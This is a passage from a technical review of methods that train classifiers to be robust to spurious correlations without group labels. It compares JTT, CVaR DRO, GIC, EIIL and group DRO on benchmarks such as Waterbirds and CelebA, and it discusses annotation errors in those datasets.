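| FEVER | 48.6% ± 0.7 | 50.5% ± 3.5 | 50.2% ± 2.8 | 2,077 |

The gain on MultiNLI is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that label errors were the cause. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi checked samples of 100 outliers and 100 other examples by hand. On FEVER they found 24 label errors among the outliers and one among the rest, and on MultiNLI they found 10 and 4. Worst-group accuracy improved on MultiNLI but not on FEVER, even though outliers and label errors were more clearly connected on FEVER. However, FEVER's worst group has only about 60 test claims, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

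Few of the removed MultiNLI examples were neutral pairs with a negation word, the group that improved. That group's recall therefore hardly changed, so the gain did not come from finding more of the worst group. Most of the outliers were entailment pairs, and removing them also lowers the entailment class's share of the total weight. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this lower weight from the effect of removing wrong labels.

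### Precise sets that cover too little

An inferred set can also be fairly precise but miss most of the target group. In principle, CVaR DRO protects every group at least as large as the set of highest-loss examples it trains on, because no such group can have a higher average loss than that set. On CelebA, however, Liu and colleagues found that the set contained only 13 percent of the blond men, and CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points below JTT's.

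A plausible reason for JTT's advantage is that it upweights more of the worst group, about 1,300 blond men compared with about 180 at a time in CVaR DRO. The worst group's share of the total weight doesn't explain the advantage, because that share is larger in CVaR DRO. CVaR DRO ignores all images outside its set, which has as many images as there are blond men, so blond men have about 13 percent of the total weight. In JTT, at its upweight factor of 50, they have about 8 percent. The explanation is still an inference, because the two sets also contain different majority images and only JTT's set stays fixed.

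Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set during the second stage on Waterbirds to test the effect of changing it. They retuned the settings for each update interval.

| Passes between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No updates (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the set fixed appears to be critical on this dataset, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that frequent updates do harm. Updating the set every 30 or 50 passes gave results at least as good as keeping it fixed. Frequent updates may do harm because an image leaves the set as soon as the network classifies it correctly. Its weight then drops from the upweight factor to 1, and the network can lose what it had learned about the image. The recomputed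 sets may also have contained fewer minority images, but Liu and colleagues don't report precision or recall for them.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Liu and colleagues tuned all the methods they compared using a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell sharply for CVaR DRO and LfF as well as JTT.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
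|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

This result doesn't clearly show that the gain can vanish while recovery stays good, because JTT's settings include the length of the first training run, and changing that also changes the error set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 passes and fell when it was much shorter or longer. Liu and colleagues also found that choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training. Both would reduce the effect of the example weights in the second stage. But JTT's two networks share most of their settings, so a weaker penalty could also leave fewer minority images in the error set.

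Han and Zou's results for GIC give a cleaner comparison because the inferred groups stayed fixed and only the stopping point of the second stage changed. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about six points lower when that point was chosen without group-labelled validation data.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy because the worst group contributes little to it. With the training proportions of Waterbirds, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.6 to 86.7 percent adds less than 0.2 points to the average. A loss of a quarter of a point on landbirds on land would cancel that gain. In some settings, using the spurious attribute even improves the average. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for standard training in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data have the same distribution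 as the training data.

The validation set doesn't have to be large. Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings with progressively smaller sets:

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The caption attributes the final drop to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth is about 60. Only about seven of those 60 show waterbirds on land, so one mistake changes that group's measured accuracy by 14 points.

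Worst-class accuracy is an alternative criterion that needs no group labels, but how well it would work depends on the make-up of the validation set. With CelebA's training proportions, raising accuracy on blond men from 47.2 to 81.1 percent would add 1.9 points to accuracy on blond people overall, the same as a rise of about two points among blond women. The criterion could therefore detect that a network predicts "not blond" too often, but it would hardly show whether the network relies on gender. On Waterbirds it would be much more sensitive to reliance on the background, because half of the validation waterbirds are on land, but balancing a validation set that way requires knowing the spurious attribute.

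## Are the annotated groups the right target?

Precision, recall and the other agreement scores treat every difference from the benchmark's annotations as a mistake. But a different set of groups could be better for training, even when researchers evaluate the final classifier on the annotated groups.

### Short-haired women in the male group

Han and Zou looked at the CelebA images that GIC put in the wrong gender group. Of these, 91.7 percent show women and 8.3 percent show men. In their examples, the women have short hair and the men have long hair, so GIC seems to sort people partly by hair length. Han and Zou call this semantic consistency, because images that look alike end up in the same group.

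The 91.7 percent is hard to interpret without knowing which images it covers. If it covers only blond people, equal error rates for men and women would produce about the same figure, because women are 94 percent of the blond people in the training data. If it covers all the training images, 58 percent of which show women, GIC makes mistakes about eight times as often on women as on men.

Han and Zou think these mistakes help Mixup. On CelebA, Mixup pastes a patch of one image into another, for example combining a blond woman with a blond man. This is meant to stop the network from linking blond hair with features typical of women. If the man has long hair, the combined image still links blond hair with long hair. GIC's male group contains more short-haired people, some of them women, so combining images from it should weaken that link more.

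The same mistakes make resampling less effective. Suppose GIC correctly groups 80 percent of the blond men but also puts 5 percent of the blond women in the blond-male group. That group then has about 1,110 men and 1,144 women. Sampling the inferred groups equally would make men about 25 percent of the blond images, instead of the 50 percent that the true groups would give. The original share is 5.7 percent, so mistakes on this scale would reduce the benefit of resampling without reversing it.

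Han and Zou suggest that semantic consistency may explain why GIC with Mixup does better than LISA, which uses the same Mixup stage with the true groups. Their worst-group accuracies, with the variation between runs, give little evidence that it does better:

| Dataset | LISA, true groups | GIC with Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3% ± 1.1 | 89.4% ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments | 72.6% ± 0.1 | 72.5% ± 0.3 |
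| Colored MNIST | 73.3% ± 0.2 | 72.2% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 89.2% ± 0.6 | 86.3% ± 0.1 |

GIC leads only on CelebA, and by much less than LISA's variation between runs. It trails on Waterbirds, although Han and Zou describe similar mistakes there, in which GIC assigns water backgrounds with prominent trees to the land group.

The explanation could still be right for CelebA, where GIC's shortfall against the true groups disappears when Mixup replaces group DRO. For groups inferred by a standard network or by EIIL, the same switch reduces the shortfall by only about one point. But on Waterbirds, the switch reduces the shortfall by 7 to 9 points for all three inference methods, and least for GIC. A direct test would start from the true groups, move only the short-haired women and long-haired men, and train with Mixup.

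### Inferred and hand-made groups on Colored MNIST

Creager and colleagues report a larger advantage for inferred groups. Colored MNIST comes with two hand-made training groups, called environments. Colour agrees with the label for 80 percent of the images in one and 90 percent in the other. They applied invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to both the hand-made groups and the groups inferred by EIIL. IRM is a form of invariant learning that aims to learn features for which the same final layer is optimal in every group. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, the best possible score is again about 75 percent.

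| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 13.8% ± 0.6 |
| IRM, hand-made groups | 65.5% ± 2.3 |
| IRM, groups inferred by EIIL | 68.4% ± 2.7 |

The inferred groups are 2.9 points ahead of the hand-made ones, about as much as the results vary between runs. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) repeated the comparison and found a smaller difference, with 68.0 percent for inferred groups and 67.5 for hand-made ones. With the paper's own version of invariant learning, the figures were 68.4 and 66.6, respectively. So the inferred groups are at least as good as the hand-made ones here, and possibly a little better.

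Creager and colleagues also explain why they might be better. IRM learns to ignore colour only because colour predicts the label differently in the two groups. Suppose most green digits have label 0 and most red digits have label 1. In the hand-made groups, the share of green digits with label 1 is 10 percent in one and 20 percent in the other. For red digits it is 90 and 80 percent. The average difference, which Creager and colleagues call the sufficiency gap, is

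$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|0.1 - 0.2| + |0.9 - 0.8|\bigr) = 0.1.$$

In the majority and minority split that EIIL is designed to find, these shares are 0 percent in one group and 100 percent in the other. The gap is 1, the largest possible value, so IRM gets a much stronger signal that colour is unreliable.

This doesn't show that departing from the annotations is useful. EIIL did better than a weak hand-made grouping by approximating a stronger one, which anyone with a colour label for every image could make exactly. When Creager and colleagues used group DRO with both EIIL's groups and the annotated groups, the annotated groups gave higher worst-group accuracy, with 84.6 percent against 78.7 on Waterbirds and 69.8 against 67.0 on CivilComments.

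### Fifteen ways to group the same data

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, varied the groups while keeping the data and training methods fixed. They started from a chest X-ray model that was less accurate for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex had not helped. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which appeared in different proportions for men and women.

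They imitated this situation in four datasets, each with a spurious attribute and a second attribute.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
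| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 95 percent of examples with one value of the second attribute and 80 percent of examples with the other. In the test data, every combination is equally common. A standard model tested on data like the training data is therefore 3 to 12 points less accurate for one value of the second attribute than for the other. Someone who saw only this difference might well group by the second attribute.

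Alloula and colleagues compared 15 groupings for group DRO and for equal sampling, which they call resampling. Some groupings used one attribute, some combined two or three, and some split existing groups in half at random. Others were completely random or had mislabelled members. They also tried 12 groupings with two methods that change the model instead of the weights: DomainInd, which trains a separate output layer for each group, and CFair, which makes the features of different groups more alike.

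The table shows the lower of the two test accuracies for the second attribute, averaged over the four datasets and over group DRO and resampling. The middle column is calculated from the group proportions and gives the matched purity against the groups normally annotated in a benchmark (label and spurious attribute combined).

| Groups used in training | Matched purity | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
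| None (standard training) | – | 70.5% |
| Label and spurious attribute | 100% | 77.9% |
| The same groups, each split in half at random | 50% | 77.8% |
| Majority and minority | 50% | 77.2% |
| Label and both attributes | 57.5% | 79.2% |
| Label and second attribute | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| Label alone | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| Second attribute alone | 44% | 69.4% |
| Random | about 25% | 69.3% |

Purity is a poor guide to which groups are useful. Grouping by label alone has a purity of 87.5 percent and gives no improvement, while the majority and minority split has a purity of 50 percent and does almost as well as the annotated groups. Two other groupings both have a purity of 57.5 percent, but their accuracies differ by more than nine points.

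Grouping by the second attribute doesn't improve accuracy even for that attribute's own groups. In this table, their accuracy is about one point below standard training, less than the variation between runs. Alloula and colleagues found clearer harm in the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Grouping by the second attribute lowered the AUC in 10 of 16 combinations of method and dataset, by as much as 0.14 for CFair on MNIST. Random groups were also usually worse than no mitigation.

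### A worked example with X-rays

Reweighting can change how much each group counts, but not the mix of examples inside it. Suppose a dataset has 800 X-rays, with 200 diseased and 200 healthy patients of each sex, and pacemaker status matches disease status for 95 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, pacemaker | 190 | 160 |
| Diseased, no pacemaker | 10 | 40 |
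| Healthy, no pacemaker | 190 | 160 |
| Healthy, pacemaker | 10 | 40 |

A classifier that looks only for pacemakers is right for 95 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men. Resampling by sex changes nothing because the two sexes are already equally common. Group DRO could give all the weight to the men, who have the lower accuracy, but the presence or absence of a pacemaker would still correctly predict the disease label for 80 percent of them.

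Grouping by disease and pacemaker, with equal weight for each of the four groups, makes pacemaker and disease agree for exactly half of the reweighted data, so the pacemaker alone is useless as a shortcut. Some imbalance remains within each sex, because women are 54 percent of the patients for whom the two agree and only 20 percent of the rest. After reweighting, pacemaker and disease agree for 73 percent of the women and 36 percent of the men. Only grouping by disease, pacemaker and sex together brings both figures to 50 percent.

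Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining imbalance to a new correlation between the second attribute and the label. In this example, sex and disease are uncorrelated after reweighting, since women make up 37 percent of both the diseased and the healthy patients. The problem is that a pacemaker still helps predict the disease when the patient's sex is known.

To generalise the argument, they calculate how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test data, using the KL divergence over the eight combinations of label and attributes. A standard bound then limits the test error:

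$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The divergence is 0.527 without reweighting, and grouping by the second attribute leaves it there. It falls to 0.113 with the usual annotated groups and to zero with all three variables. The last term of the bound is therefore 51, 24 and 0 percentage points. (The published values match the divergence in the opposite direction from the printed formula, but the bound holds either way.)

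The correlation between divergence and test AUC is between 0.73 and 0.97 in strength, but it mostly reflects the difference between two clusters of groupings. Six of the 15 groupings have a divergence of 0.527, and eight have one between 0.113 and 0.189. The calculation also requires knowing the test distribution, which Alloula and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice.

The best groups for training can therefore differ from the groups used for evaluation, which in this study are the two sexes. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, the annotated groups already combine the label with the main spurious attribute, and this kind of grouping works well in the study. The results are stronger evidence against using agreement to measure usefulness than against training with the annotated groups.

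Group DRO and resampling also outperformed standard training when half of the group labels were noisy. The noise was mild, though, because the wrong labels seem to follow the original group proportions. Few majority examples then receive a minority label, and the precision of each minority group is still about 53 percent. In the calculation based on Stromberg and colleagues, flipping only 5 percent of labels reduced precision to 44 percent.

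### Errors in the annotations

Inferred groups sometimes disagree with the annotations because the annotations are wrong. Waterbirds takes its labels from the species names in CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script searches for waterbird names anywhere in the species name, so it finds "tern" in "Western" and labels the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Matching whole words reduces the share of waterbirds from about 23 to 21.1 percent. A table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) repeats the error, listing both species as waterbirds, along with the Eastern Towhee, whose name also contains "tern".

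The corrected list has 43 waterbird species, so these three species would make up about 6.5 percent of the original waterbirds. If their images are spread evenly, about 69 of the 1,057 training images labelled as waterbirds on water actually show landbirds on water, a minority group with 184 annotated images. If the network classified these images as landbirds, they would enter JTT's error set, where they could make up as many as half of the 136 images labelled as waterbirds on water. They would count as wrongly included majority images in agreement scores, even though their combination of bird and background is unusual. Upweighting them would still teach the network the wrong label.

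The labeling errors also affect the test score. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93.5 percent on the annotated waterbirds on land. When methods score near this level, the differences between them may partly reflect how well each one learns the mistaken labels.

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found another fault. Some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed such images by hand and corrected the mislabelled species. On the corrected dataset, worst-group accuracy was 80.8 percent for standard training and 89.3 percent for group DRO. They compare the 80.8 percent with the 60 percent that Sagawa and colleagues had reported, but the corrections can't explain the whole difference, because Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5 percent from standard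 training on the original dataset after a thorough search over settings.

CUB's species labels contain errors too. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) uses a corrected version that leaves out 252 images because their true species is not among the 200 in the dataset. Many of the other corrections probably don't matter for Waterbirds, because a gull mislabeled as another gull species is still labeled a waterbird.

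### Telling a useful departure from a failure

One reply is that without annotations, nobody can tell whether unexpected groups are useful or wrong. Han and Zou needed CelebA's gender labels to find GIC's mistakes, and measuring the worst-group accuracies that might justify those mistakes also requires annotations.

EIIL can infer groups that lead to a worse model than standard training would. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20 percent wrong, training on EIIL's groups worked at least as well as training on the hand-made ones. With less than 10 percent wrong, EIIL failed, while standard training did well. Colour agrees with the label for 85 percent of the training images on average, so when only 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the digit's shape predicts the label better than colour does, and the first network learns shape. EIIL then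 separates images whose label agrees with their shape from those whose label doesn't, and IRM trains the final model to ignore shape.

The sufficiency gap reaches its maximum of 1 both for an ideal split that exposes the misleading colour and for an ideal split that exposes the genuine shape, so EIIL's criterion can't distinguish them. EIIL did well at every noise level when Creager and colleagues gave it a first classifier that used only colour, but building that classifier required knowing which feature was spurious.

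Training may need few annotations or none. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained network relies on most, then trains the network for one more pass. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 78.0 percent on CelebA without using group labels for training or for choosing settings, though they still needed the labels to measure that accuracy.

Creager and colleagues suggest choosing the first network using validation data whose shift is similar in kind to that of the test data, but not identical. This would avoid labelling groups, but someone would still have to know what kind of shift to expect. Alloula and colleagues tested how much the choice of validation groups matters for JTT. On the chest X-rays, choosing settings by overall accuracy gave an AUC of 0.734, slightly below the 0.740 of standard training. Choosing them using groups defined by both disease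 and pacemaker status gave 0.791.

Using more attributes didn't always help. When Alloula and colleagues also divided the validation groups by sex, the AUC on the X-rays fell to 0.682, perhaps because some groups were too small to measure accuracy reliably. This grouping did best for training with group DRO and resampling, but it was the worst of those they tried for choosing JTT's settings on this dataset.
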